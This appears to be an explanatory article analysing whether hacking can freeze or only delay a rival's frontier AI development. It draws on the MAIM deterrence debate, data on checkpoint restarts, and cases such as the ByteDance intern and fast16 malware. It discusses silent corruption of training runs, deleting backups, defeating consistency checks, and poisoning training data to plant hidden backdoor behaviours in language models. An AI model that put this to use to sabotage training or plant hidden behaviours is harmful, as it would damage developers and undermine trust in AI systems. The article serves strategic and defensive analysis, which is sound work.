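# Whether cyber sabotage can freeze a rival's AI progress or only delay it

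## What would it mean to freeze a rival's AI progress?

Cyber sabotage of an AI project is the use of hacking to stop, spoil or slow a company's or state's development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. It differs from espionage, which copies a rival's work without interrupting it. The subject drew wide attention in 2025, when a group of American writers argued that governments would come to see a rival's lead in AI as a threat to their survival and would try to sabotage it. Much of the debate since then has been about whether states would dare, which is a separate question from how long the damage would last. A project is only delayed if it loses a month and then carries on, but it is frozen if it cannot move forward for as long as its enemy wishes.

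### What an AI project consists of

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, lists three inputs that produce modern AI: computing power (compute), data and algorithms. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) lists accelerators (the specialised chips that train and run models), electricity, cooling water, data sets and skilled workers, and treats each as something one nation can build up and another can degrade. A working project also has money and the products of its own past work. The table lists the parts and what hacking can do to each.

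| Part | What it is | What a cyber operation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | AI chips in data centres, with their networks, power and cooling | Halt it, make it err, in some cases damage it |
| Weights and checkpoints | The numbers that make up a trained model, and saved copies from which training can resume | Copy, alter or delete whatever sits on machines it can reach |
| Data | The material from which models learn | Delete or contaminate it |
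| Code | The software that trains, tests and runs models | Delete it or plant errors in it |
| Ideas | Methods and design know-how | Copy them, and destroy some written records |
| Staff | Researchers, engineers, operators | Waste their time |
| Money | Funds for chips, power and salaries | Raise the project's costs |

Compute is the most concentrated of these. Project Rainier, the Anthropic–Amazon site in Indiana, runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. An intruder might idle all of those chips, but they would still be there once the operators regained control.

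Ideas are among the hardest things for a saboteur to destroy. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that its methods are spread across code on many machines, documents, conversations and people's heads. Their concern is that this makes theft easier. It also makes sabotage harder, because researchers would still remember how they built the last model even if a saboteur wiped the company's files.

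How far hackers could get into such a project is partly guesswork. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-funded attackers. It also found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025, so the evidence that such projects are vulnerable comes more from known weaknesses than from known break-ins of this kind.

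### Delay, slowdown and freeze

A *delay* is a one-off loss of time, after which the project resumes at its former pace. A *slowdown* is a lower pace that lasts as long as the attacks do. A *freeze* holds progress at or near zero for as long as the attacker wishes.

Suppose a project working at a steady rate would finish in 24 months without attacks, and each successful attack stops it for three months. Those three months are the *recovery time*, which includes any work the staff must redo. The same attack can produce any of the three outcomes, depending on how often it happens.

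| Outcome | Attacks land at the end of month | Work done by month 24 | Completion, if attacks then cease |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | none | 24 months' worth | Month 24 |
| Delay | 6 | 21 months' worth | Month 27 |
| Slowdown | 6 and 15 | 18 months' worth | Month 30 |
| Freeze | 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21 | 6 months' worth | Month 42 |

In the slowdown, the attacker strikes every nine months, so the project loses three months out of every nine and moves at two-thirds of its old pace. In the freeze, each new attack lands just as the project has recovered from the previous one. The project still keeps its first six months of work, and it starts moving again three months after the last attack, so the attacker has to keep attacking to maintain the freeze.

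Real projects move at an uneven pace, and researchers can go on thinking, and often coding, while the machines are down. An attack may also miss some of the rival's compute. If its *coverage*, the share of relevant compute it affects, is well short of full, the attack tends to slow progress rather than freeze it, however often it is repeated. David Abecassis makes this point in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He argues that a large country's chips differ in make and belong to different operators, so defenders would probably notice a spreading attack and cut it off, by switching off the power if necessary, before it reached most of the chips.

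Abecassis also describes tabletop exercises in which people play out an AI race between the United States and China. The two sides commonly sabotaged each other, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted development. He calls this a limited sample, and the outcome of such a game depends on what its designers and players already believe about sabotage.

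Writers mean different things by successful sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a "Threat of Sabotage" regime in which countries keep one another's AI capabilities low through attacks or the fear of them, which is close to a freeze. Delaney uses a much lower threshold in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate over artificial superintelligence (ASI, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field). He counts Chinese sabotage as real if it delays American AI by at least six months. The slowdown in the table would meet that threshold by month 24, and a single attack with a six-month recovery time would also meet it.

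### Interruption, silent corruption and physical damage

Information security has long divided its task into confidentiality (keeping secrets), integrity (keeping systems free of tampering) and availability (keeping systems running). *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies this division to AI. Two of the three ways to damage a project follow directly from it.

*Interruption* is a loss of availability. The machines stop or the staff cannot use them, and everyone knows it. Banerjee and Aarne think companies already guard fairly well against this because they immediately lose revenue and customers during an outage.

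*Silent corruption* is a loss of integrity in which errors in computation, data or code spoil results while the machines keep running. The project keeps spending compute and working hours on results it will later have to discard, so the loss grows until someone notices. Banerjee and Aarne consider integrity neglected, but they do not think every breach of it is hard to find. Ordinary performance tests should reveal sabotage that simply makes a finished model less capable. Their study does not cover errors or inefficiencies planted in the systems that do the training, but they consider such sabotage quite plausible in an intense arms race. It may also be harder to detect, since a project that is merely running slower than it could has no unsabotaged version of itself for comparison.

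*Physical damage* to equipment lasts until somebody repairs or replaces it. The clearest recent cases involved drones. Help Net Security reports that Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and that debris from a downed drone damaged another in Bahrain. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres of Yandex, the Russian internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. These attacks show how exposed the buildings are, but they show much less about hacking, which can break machinery only by misdirecting the systems that control it, as the Stuxnet worm did with Iranian uranium centrifuges.

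Theft is a loss of confidentiality that leaves the victim with everything it had before, so it does not belong on this list. It can still matter to a race, depending on who is ahead.

### Leaders and followers

In most of the literature, a follower attacks a leader. Delaney uses the example of China sabotaging the United States for simplicity, and notes that the same logic applies to any pair of rivals. He suggests that Russia might have even more reason to attack, since unlike China it has little hope of competing in AI. With hacking tools, the reverse case is at least as natural, because a state or company whose better AI makes it better at hacking could use that advantage to keep a follower from catching up.

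A follower that loses a model or a year of research can replace part of it from outside, by reading what the leader publishes, using open-weight models (which anyone may download) or stealing the leader's secrets. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States in the years up to 2025 and could very likely steal an American model if it wanted one. A leader that loses its newest method, however, has nobody ahead of it to copy, so it has to reconstruct the work from its own records and its staff's knowledge.

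A leader usually has more chips than a follower, spread over more sites, so it can lose a large share and still have enough for its most important training run. A follower with few chips may have no such reserve, and without chips it can make only limited use of copied ideas. Delaney similarly suggests that a shortage of compute might keep China from competing even if it had the same models as the United States. A typical follower is therefore hurt more by losing compute, and a leader by losing know-how, which is the hardest to destroy by hacking.

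How much delay an attacker needs also depends on whether it is behind or ahead. A follower that is six months behind can catch up by delaying the leader six months, provided that its own work continues undisturbed. In a comment beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of sabotage as a deterrent went further and counted the theft of model weights as sabotage, because it narrows the gap. For a leader that wants to hold a follower back permanently, no fixed delay is enough.

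### The MAIM proposal

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats sabotage as part of grand strategy. Dan Hendrycks (director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) wrote the paper and named their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

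The argument starts from the belief that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, or lose control of it and bring disaster on everyone. Rivals cannot rely on that state's promises, so they would rather sabotage its project than wait for it to finish. If every state expects this, none gains by racing ahead, and all have a reason to accept limits on what they build. Hendrycks and his co-authors offered this as both a description of current relations between great powers and a situation worth preserving.

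The attacks form an escalation ladder of increasingly severe steps, from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to kinetic attacks (physical strikes on data centres, for instance with missiles). At the top are wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. Abecassis sees two uses for such a ladder. It gives the other side a chance to back down at each step, and it suits an attacker who has to try the lower steps to find out whether they work. The second use is relevant to cyber sabotage because an attacker who was sure that hacking would freeze a project would have much less need for missiles.

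Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that a dangerous AI project is relatively easy to sabotage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) later gave the reasons. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and too hot to hide easily underground. Security at most AI companies is lax. The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and effort that a company in a race can hardly spare.

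These are good reasons to think AI projects are vulnerable, but only the lax security is mainly about hacking. The size of the buildings matters mainly for missile strikes, and a state can block chip supplies with export bans or a blockade. An attack that is easy to carry out may also have only a brief effect. MAIM requires a longer one, because Hendrycks and Khoja hope it can hold off destabilising projects "for some years", until states have built a verification system to replace it. They do not propose using it to stop all AI work. Their main example of a project worth stopping is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human help. They add that the threat would be useful even against a state that kept racing anyway.

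### Rebuilding, relocating and dispersing

Wildeford and Delaney doubted that the attacks would achieve what MAIM requires. They argued that nuclear deterrence works partly because a retaliatory strike is almost certain to succeed, while the success of an attack on an AI project is less certain. Cyberattacks alone may not prevent development completely, because the victim can rebuild a ruined data centre or move its training to another one. It can also put its machines underground or, as methods for distributed training improve, spread the work over many sites.

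Hendrycks and Khoja replied that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear war, because it does not rest on retaliation. Their reply addresses the comparison but not the practical objection, since a pre-emptive attack also has to work.

Rebuilding repairs physical damage. Relocation lets work continue after an interruption at one site, if another site has spare chips. Dispersal keeps one attack from reaching most of the project. None of these three remedies does much against silent corruption, because flawed code or data is still flawed after the project moves it to a new building.

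All three also take time, though Wildeford and Delaney do not estimate how much. Delaney's later review includes the counter-argument that compute is currently highly centralised and fairly easy to sabotage, and that hardening it would be slow and costly enough to let a rival catch up. He still gave only about a 25% chance that the dynamics of MAIM would slow AI development by six months or more. That estimate also reflects his doubts about whether China would attack and whether the United States would give way.

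*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether the attacks would get in at all. Large, well-funded and perhaps state-backed projects will plausibly have much better security than today's companies. If they became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, MAIM would rest on the threat of missiles alone, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. Better defences would lengthen the *repeat interval*, the time from the start of one successful attack to the start of the next, while rebuilding, relocation and dispersal shorten the recovery time or shrink the share of the project that an attack can stop. The project stays frozen only if the recovery time is at least as long as the repeat interval after every attack, even as the victim works to change both.

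## How quickly can training restart from a saved checkpoint?

Large training runs often stop because one of their thousands of machines breaks down, so AI companies have had a lot of practice restarting them. After an ordinary hardware failure, a run usually resumes from its latest saved checkpoint in well under an hour. An attack that only crashes the run delays training little more than one of these failures. The delay can grow to days or months if the attacker also destroys the checkpoints, or if the staff no longer trust their machines.

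### What happens when a run stops

*FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical time between failures for a single AI chip at about 80,000 hours, or nine years. But a cluster of 16,000 chips breaks down every few hours, and one broken chip normally stops the whole run because the chips divide the model and the data among them and exchange results at every step. Restarting the run takes five steps.

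1. The system has to detect the failure. The healthy chips may simply be waiting for data from the broken one, and Nvidia's standard communication software waits ten minutes by default before it gives up. Direct checks on the hardware are faster. At ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, they reveal common faults in chips, networks and operating systems within a minute, as Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, report.
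2. The operators or their software have to find the faulty machine and replace it. At ByteDance it takes 2 to 15 minutes to locate a fault that produces clear error messages, but one unexplained stall took the staff more than an hour and a half. A spare machine that is already set up can step in quickly. Without one, allocating new machines can take up to five minutes, as Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, found at Meta.
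3. The chips have to reconnect with one another. This took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips in Meta's tests and about 200 seconds with 98,000.
4. Each machine has to load its part of the checkpoint, which takes from tens of seconds to several minutes. The first training step after a restart is also slow. At Meta it could take several minutes, against about 20 seconds for a normal step.
5. The run has to redo the work it did after the latest save. Zhao and colleagues give 30 minutes as a typical interval between saves. A failure at a random moment wipes out half an interval's work on average.

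### How much time ordinary failures cost

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3, a model it released in 2024, on 16,384 chips. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, or about once every 2.8 hours, and that 419 of those stops were unexpected. Meta later ran training jobs on about 32,000 chips and lost only 3–5% of the training time.

The same method works much worse on about 100,000 chips, because there are more parts to fail and each restart takes longer. Salpekar and colleagues put the failure rate at one every 18 minutes and the restart time at up to 10 minutes. A 10-minute restart leaves 8 minutes of training in every 18, so the *effective training time*, the share of clock time in which a run makes lasting progress, is 44%.

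Even 44% is too high, because it leaves out the work that the run has to redo. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHOENIX*, report that Meta writes a checkpoint to permanent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. On average, a failure would destroy another 16.7 minutes of work. If the stops came exactly 18 minutes apart, the run would get 8 minutes of work done between them and never reach its next save. Real failures are irregular, so some stretches would be long enough to reach a save, but a company in this position would have to save much more often or find another way to recover.

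Meta found another way. Its engineers divided the chips into 12 groups of 8,192, each of which holds a full copy of the model and trains on its own share of the data. When a chip fails, only its group drops out. The other 11 soon carry on, and the repaired group copies the current state from one of them, so the run loses hardly any finished work. Repairing a group still takes about 10 minutes, but the whole run stalls for only 3 of them. For the other 7 it works at 11/12 of its normal speed:

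(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80%

This 80% is a projection from a single short test on 98,000 chips. The run stalled for about three minutes when a group dropped out and for another 100 seconds when it rejoined. The engineers traced 90 seconds of the first stall to a power-control feature and a software bug. They have since fixed the bug and found a remedy for the power-control problem. The two stalls will total about three minutes only if both remedies work as expected.

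Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance achieved an effective training time of up to 97% over a much longer period, three months, on a smaller cluster of 9,600 chips. They recorded 175 incidents during that run, including 20 deliberate stops to change code or data. Three per cent of three months is about 65 hours, or a little over 20 minutes per incident. One reason so little time was lost is that ByteDance's system can save a checkpoint at every step, so a crash destroys almost no work. The system keeps checkpoints in the memory of each machine and of a partner machine, and saving them slows training by less than 1%.

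Researchers have achieved still faster restarts on small clusters. Zhao and colleagues cut recovery on 128 chips from about 1,000 seconds to 29, and Xie and colleagues replaced failed machines in under 40 seconds on up to 512 chips. These times may not hold for 100,000 chips, since reconnecting takes longer as a cluster grows. But companies have a strong commercial reason to keep shortening restarts whether or not they fear sabotage, and every improvement reduces what an attacker gains from a crash.

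### What the loss depends on

Suppose a training run saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and takes 10 minutes to restart, and its operators copy a checkpoint offline once a week. If an attacker stops the run on day 40, the time lost depends mostly on the age of the newest surviving checkpoint.

| Newest surviving copy | Work to redo | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic save | 15 minutes on average, 30 at most | About 25 minutes on average |
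| Weekly offline copy | Up to 7 days | Up to a week, plus restoration |
| None | All 40 days | About 40 days, plus setting up the run again |

In the first case, an attacker who wanted to freeze the run with crashes alone would have to crash it again within 40 minutes, before it saved another checkpoint. If the project saved a checkpoint at every training step, as ByteDance can, crashes 40 minutes apart would only slow the run down.

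Restoring an offline copy is much quicker than redoing a week's work. Han and colleagues calculate that a full checkpoint takes up 14 bytes for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint for a trillion-parameter model would therefore be about 14 terabytes and take roughly three hours to transfer at 10 gigabits per second. An operator who made offline copies daily instead of weekly would cut the most work it could lose from seven days to one.

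When no checkpoint survives, the loss grows with the age of the run. Repeating the run should still take less time than the original, because the staff know which settings worked and, unless the attacker also destroyed the code, can start with its final version, which may run faster. ByteDance's engineers kept improving their code during two large runs, and by the end the chips were working 1.25 and 1.58 times as efficiently as at the start.

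A copy of the weights alone would also help. In the compact form that chips use for calculation, the weights take up only a seventh of a full checkpoint, but they contain most of what the model has learned. The rest is mainly a more precise copy of the weights and a record of recent adjustments to them. The training software needs both to resume exactly where it stopped. Without them, staff could still continue from the compact weights, but they might lose some time while training stabilized.

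### Backups within an intruder's reach

Engineers decide where to keep checkpoints based on which machines are likely to fail together. Han and colleagues distinguish three cases. After a software crash, the copy in the machine's own memory survives. If the machine fails, a copy on a neighbouring machine survives. If a whole rack loses power, only the copy in remote storage survives. Their system keeps the copy on the neighbouring machine within the same rack because rack failures are rare and nearby copies are faster to make.

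This arrangement protects against accidents, but an intruder with administrator access could delete the copies in all three places if the same accounts controlled them. To survive deliberate deletion, a copy has to be offline or in storage that the people and software running the training cannot erase.

ByteDance makes a similar assumption when it sets aside spare machines. Wan and colleagues keep four spares for a job on 1,024 machines, which is enough in 99% of cases if failures are independent and each affects only one machine, but an intruder could disable hundreds at once. Meta's redesign would also lose its advantage if all 12 groups stopped together, because no healthy group would be left to copy from. Meta would then have to restart the whole run from permanent storage. That takes minutes if the storage is intact, so the backups are far more important than the spares.

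The best-documented recent loss of this kind was an accident outside the AI industry. In September 2025 a fire at the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon knocked out 709 information systems. Within a week, officials judged that the G-Drive, an internal cloud drive holding 858 terabytes of civil servants' work files, would be hard to recover because it had no backup, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*.

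State auditors published their findings a year later, and 김 (2026) summarised them in the Herald Business article *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공”*. The centre had left the G-Drive and a large fire-service data set out of its backups because the files were bulky and unstructured, and both are permanently lost. Another 237 systems had backups, but in the same server room as the originals, so the fire destroyed both. Only 54 of the 709 systems had disaster-recovery arrangements, and the government used just 7 of those in the recovery. The auditors put the damage at 351 billion won, more than two thirds of it indirect, such as lost files and wasted working time.

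Repairing such gaps is slow. A year after the fire, the government did not expect to finish disaster recovery for the centre's 97 main systems until 2028, the business daily 이데일리 reported in *‘행정망 마비’ 되풀이 막을까…윤호중, 화재 1년 국정자원 점검* (2026).

Checkpoints are also bulky, unstructured files, so an AI company could easily make the same mistake. It would have less excuse, because storing as much data as the lost drive held, equivalent to about 60 full checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model, costs very little compared with a cluster of 100,000 chips. The fire destroyed only what was in one building, whereas an intruder might delete remote copies and leave the machines intact. An offline copy kept elsewhere would protect against both, so a project that regularly makes one should not lose a whole training run to hacking.

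### Machines that nobody can trust

An ordinary restart is fast partly because it changes so little. Wan and colleagues cite this as an advantage of their system, which changes only a few machines after a failure and leaves the rest as they were. After a break-in, this is dangerous because anything the intruder planted on the unchanged machines would still be there.

Before restarting training safely, staff would have to find out how the intruder got in, close that route, reinstall software on the affected machines, and replace passwords and keys. They would also have to check that the intruder had not altered the code or the checkpoint, which is harder if the attack involved silent corruption. The restart studies measure none of this because they cover only broken machines and faulty code, so their figures of 3 or 10 minutes are a minimum for the recovery time after an attack.

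If the clean-up takes two weeks and a recent checkpoint survives, the project loses two weeks and about 25 minutes. The checkpoint preserves the earlier work but does not shorten the clean-up. The staff could reduce the loss by returning machines to service as they clean them. If they worked at a steady rate and the training could run on part of the cluster, half the machines would be available on average, and the project would lose about one week's progress instead of two.

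A company in a close race might restart at once from the latest checkpoint and investigate while the run continued. This would cut the stoppage to minutes, but an intruder who still had access could stop the run again sooner than if the company had investigated first.

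## Does hidden corruption set a project back longer than a crash?

Staff notice a crash within minutes, so the newest checkpoint is usually sound and the run loses little. With silent corruption, the run keeps saving checkpoints that contain the errors until someone notices. Staff then have to go back to a checkpoint from before the corruption started, however old it is. Hidden corruption can therefore set a project back by weeks, compared with perhaps minutes for a crash.

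### Adding up the loss

If a clean checkpoint survives from just before the corruption began, the sum is simple:

loss = time to detection + time to diagnosis + restart

Time to detection runs from the first error to when someone notices a problem. Time to diagnosis is how long the staff then take to find and remove the cause. If they skip this step, the faulty machine or altered code will soon spoil the clean checkpoint too.

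Suppose corruption enters a training run on day 40. The staff notice on day 60, stop the run, and take another 5 days to find the cause. On day 65 they restart from the day-40 checkpoint. The restart takes about 10 minutes, as it would after any crash, but the project has lost 25 days.

Suppose the same project deletes its checkpoints after 14 days to save space. On day 60 its oldest copy dates from day 46, six days after the corruption began, so it has no clean copy left and has to restart the run from the beginning. It loses 65 days in total, made up of the 40 good days, the 20 corrupted days and the 5 days of diagnosis.

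| Checkpoints the project keeps | Newest clean copy | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| One from every day of the run | Day 40 | 25 days |
| One from every week of the run | Between day 33 and day 40 | 25 to 32 days |
| Only those from the last 14 days | None | 65 days |

The weekly archive adds just 52 checkpoints a year, but it helps only if the staff can tell which copies are clean. If they know only that the corruption began between day 30 and day 40, the safe choice is to go back to day 30, which raises the loss from 25 days to 35. If they choose a later copy that turns out to be corrupted, they will spend more time training a corrupted model.

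The sum is also a worst case, because it counts everything after day 40 as worthless. Mild corruption may leave a usable model. If errors slow a model's learning by 5% for 100 days but do no other harm, the project loses five days' progress and can keep the result. Severe errors waste more of each day, but they tend to show up sooner in the measurements staff take throughout a run. An attacker who wants to stay hidden for a long time will therefore often have to do little damage per day.

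However, some damage does not appear in those measurements. A model may learn a hidden behaviour that ordinary tests never trigger. Corruption may also spoil the small experiments researchers use to choose their methods. If a false result leads them to drop a good idea, they may work without it for months, and restoring a checkpoint would not recover that time.

### Accidental corruption at Meta

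Chips sometimes calculate wrongly without breaking down, so AI companies have to look for silent corruption even when nobody is attacking them. Salpekar and colleagues classified 678 unexpected interruptions of a recurring training job on about 32,000 chips at Meta. They attributed 37 (5.5%) to numerical errors or silent data corruption. Seven machines caused all 37. Finding the cause took from several hours to multiple days.

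Meta's engineers can trace a stalled run much faster. They built a tool that takes under five seconds to collect data from every chip and identify the machine the others are waiting for. To test it, they deliberately caused about 1,500 failures in smaller jobs, and the tool identified the right machine for 97.8% of the failures. A machine that calculates wrongly keeps pace with the others, so this method does not find it.

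Corruption can leave only a small visible trace. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters in a model with 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The engineers worked out which machine had been handling that part of the model and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

The engineers also developed a check for faulty machines. Two training runs on the same data normally give slightly different results, because some of the fastest calculation methods are not exactly repeatable. The engineers switch those methods off and train individual machines on identical data. Sound machines should then produce identical checkpoints, so a machine whose checkpoint differs is suspect.

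We can learn more from these figures about diagnosing errors than about detecting them. Some of the 37 interruptions came from calculations that returned an error value instead of a number, which is easy to notice even if the cause is hard to find. Salpekar and colleagues do not report how long the truly silent errors went unnoticed, and they could not count any that nobody found. The job lost little training time overall, so the engineers probably did much of their investigating while the run continued on other machines. The sum overstates the time lost by a project that can do this.

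Five days is therefore a reasonable guess for diagnosing a hard accidental fault. Deliberate corruption could take longer to trace. The trouble from a bad chip ends when staff remove the machine, but a saboteur can move elsewhere, or stop for a while and begin again.

### The ByteDance intern

A disputed case at ByteDance suggests how long such a search might take. The company dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024 and then sued him. According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance accused him of tampering with a research project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. It said that its official projects and other business had not suffered. Tian repeatedly denied involvement at the time.

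The size of the damage is also in dispute. Fortune (2024) reported that Chinese social media posts alleged losses of up to $10 million. TechNode (2024) reported in October that ByteDance called such claims exaggerated, including one that the incident had affected more than 8,000 chips. ByteDance sued the intern for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. Insurance Journal (2024) noted that it was unusual for a Chinese company to sue an intern, especially for so much.

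The court ordered Tian to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the company's claim for 8 million and its demand for a public apology, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), an article from the technology desk of a Chinese news site. ByteDance filed an appeal, which was still pending in October 2026. An earlier article, 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), cites a ruling seen by Bloomberg under which Tian also forfeited all his pay.

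Tian now admits that he interfered with another intern's work. He says he made the intern's program stop or hang about five times in roughly ten days because he objected to how the intern treated the rest of the team. If his account is complete, the case was closer to a series of interruptions than to silent corruption.

Several former colleagues give a different account in a document that 凤凰网科技 obtained. They say the interference lasted about four months and affected two projects. LlamaGen was an intern-led study that used no more than 100 chips, while Goku was a video-generation model to which ByteDance was moving a growing share of its computing power. Three people signed the document, and the journalists found that two of them were joint first authors on the Goku project. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new allegations when the article appeared.

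According to the colleagues, the Goku team knew early on that something was wrong. Its training runs often malfunctioned between May and July 2024. Staff went through the logs, repeated jobs and tried to reproduce the faults on other machines. Only a few machines were malfunctioning at any time, so the cause could have been the hardware, the data, the settings or the code. The faults also came and went, so when training recovered after a change, nobody could tell whether the change had fixed the problem.

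The search ended by luck when, on 30 July, a team member noticed strange changes to the code on one machine. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. The next day the team found more suspicious code in Tian's personal directory. According to the document, he had been attending the meetings where his colleagues discussed the faults.

If this is accurate, the team noticed the problem quickly but took up to three months to diagnose it, far longer than any of Meta's investigations took. The team kept working between failures, so it lost less than three months' progress. Its members later published a paper on Goku, so the sabotage slowed the team only temporarily. ByteDance's other projects continued throughout. Tian also had legitimate access to the team's machines and inside knowledge of its work, both of which a foreign hacker would have to gain and keep.

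Once the team had its first real clue, it needed only about a day to find the rest. Routinely comparing the code on each machine with an approved copy might have given it that clue months earlier. A company that learns this from one attack should diagnose the next one faster.

### fast16 and wrong answers that agree

States were working on silent corruption long before modern AI. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026), a report by the research team of the security company SentinelOne, describes malware whose main components date from 2005, at least five years before Stuxnet. The malware looked for certain high-precision calculation programs and made small, systematic changes to their results.

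The researchers compared its search patterns with a large collection of software from the period and found fewer than ten files that matched two or more of them. The strongest matches were with LS-DYNA, PKPM and MOHID, which engineers used to simulate crash tests, analyse structures and model water. LS-DYNA also appears in public reporting on Iranian computer modelling relevant to nuclear weapons.

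The security specialist Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, thinks a state almost certainly built the malware, probably the United States, and says it was deployed against Iran. SentinelLABS points to a related clue in leaked material from the US National Security Agency, where the name "fast16" appears on a list of software that the agency's hackers were supposed to leave alone if they found it on a target's computer.

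The malware stayed obscure for about two decades. Someone uploaded part of it to VirusTotal, a public service that checks files with many antivirus programs, nearly ten years before SentinelLABS published its report. At publication, only one of those programs flagged the file as malicious, and with limited confidence. This long obscurity does not show that any victim trusted false results for that long. Engineers may have caught the errors in physical tests, or replaced the affected computers, without learning the cause. SentinelLABS has not identified all the programs the malware was meant to alter, and nobody has published an estimate of how long it delayed any victim.

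SentinelLABS notes that a victim could have defeated the malware by repeating a calculation on a separate system. The designers seem to have expected this, because they made the malware spread to other computers on the same network. A second computer in the same building might then give the same wrong answer as the first, and the engineers would take the agreement as confirmation.

Meta's repeatable-run check has a similar limitation. It flags a machine whose results differ from the others, which works well for finding a faulty chip. If an intruder had altered the software on every machine in the same way, the results would all match and the check would flag nothing. To catch that, a project needs a reference machine that the intruder cannot reach, with software from a separate, trusted source.

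AI developers have an advantage over the engineers whom fast16 targeted because they can test the model itself as often as they like, on questions with known answers. Engineers often rely on a simulation because the real test is expensive, dangerous or forbidden, so a wrong result can go unchallenged for years. Errors that badly damaged an AI model would lower its test scores within days, but a modest loss of efficiency would be harder to spot, as Banerjee and Aarne warn.

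### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data so that the model learns something its developers did not intend. Developers collect much of their text from the public internet, so some of this material may enter a project without anyone breaking in.

In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of documents needed to poison a model stayed nearly constant as models grew. About 250 were enough for every model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they learn from more text.

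The result is worrying for security, but it is weak evidence that poisoning could stop a rival's progress. The poisoned models learned one narrow behaviour, producing gibberish after a particular phrase. They otherwise worked normally, and their training finished on time. To hold a project back, an attacker would have to make its models worse at most tasks, and the experiment gives no reason to think a few hundred documents could do that. The tested models were also much smaller than frontier models, so the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complicated behaviours.

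Poisoning could still cause a delay if the developers discovered it late. Going back to an earlier checkpoint alone would not be enough, because the resumed run would use the same documents. The staff would have to find a few hundred bad documents among many millions, or train the unwanted behaviour out of the finished model and test whether it had gone. The second option would usually be quicker, since it keeps the work already done. It also leaves more doubt, because the staff may never know whether the documents they missed affected the model in other ways.

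### Doubt as a weapon

In his review of the deterrence debate, Delaney suggests that an attacker might not need to tamper with anything, because a mere claim of tampering could make a state distrust its own models. A government about to use an AI system in its armed forces would have to take such a claim seriously, and no set of tests can prove that a model has no hidden behaviours. The poisoning experiment makes the claim easier to believe, since a rival would have needed to plant so little.

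Abecassis is more sceptical about this kind of sabotage. He argues in *Refining MAIM* that developers monitor training closely and can roll it back if something goes wrong. Monitoring and rollback work well against corruption that harms a model's learning, as long as the developers have kept a clean checkpoint. They work less well against a hidden behaviour, which may leave every measurement looking normal. They also don't help much against a false claim of sabotage, because the staff have no error to find and no date to roll back to, so they can only search until they are satisfied.

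Even so, an unsupported claim of sabotage is unlikely to halt a project. Rivals have an obvious motive to lie, and a government that stopped work whenever one of them claimed sabotage would let them halt its project at will. An attacker could make the claim more convincing by revealing something only an intruder would know, but that would help the defenders find the break-in, and the attacker might lose its access.

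The government could also investigate without stopping research. During a three-month audit of its newest model, for example, it might keep that model out of weapons and intelligence work while its researchers continued developing the next one. Delaney's argument is therefore a stronger reason to expect delays in using AI than in building it.

Automated AI research would weaken that distinction. If AI systems did most of the work of developing their successors, doubts about the current model would extend to the code it had written and the models it had helped to train. The developers could fall back on an older model they still trusted, or have a model from a different company check the work. If the older model did research at half the speed, the project would lose a month and a half of progress during a three-month audit, plus any recent work the auditors threw out.

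## How long does it take to replace lost computing power?

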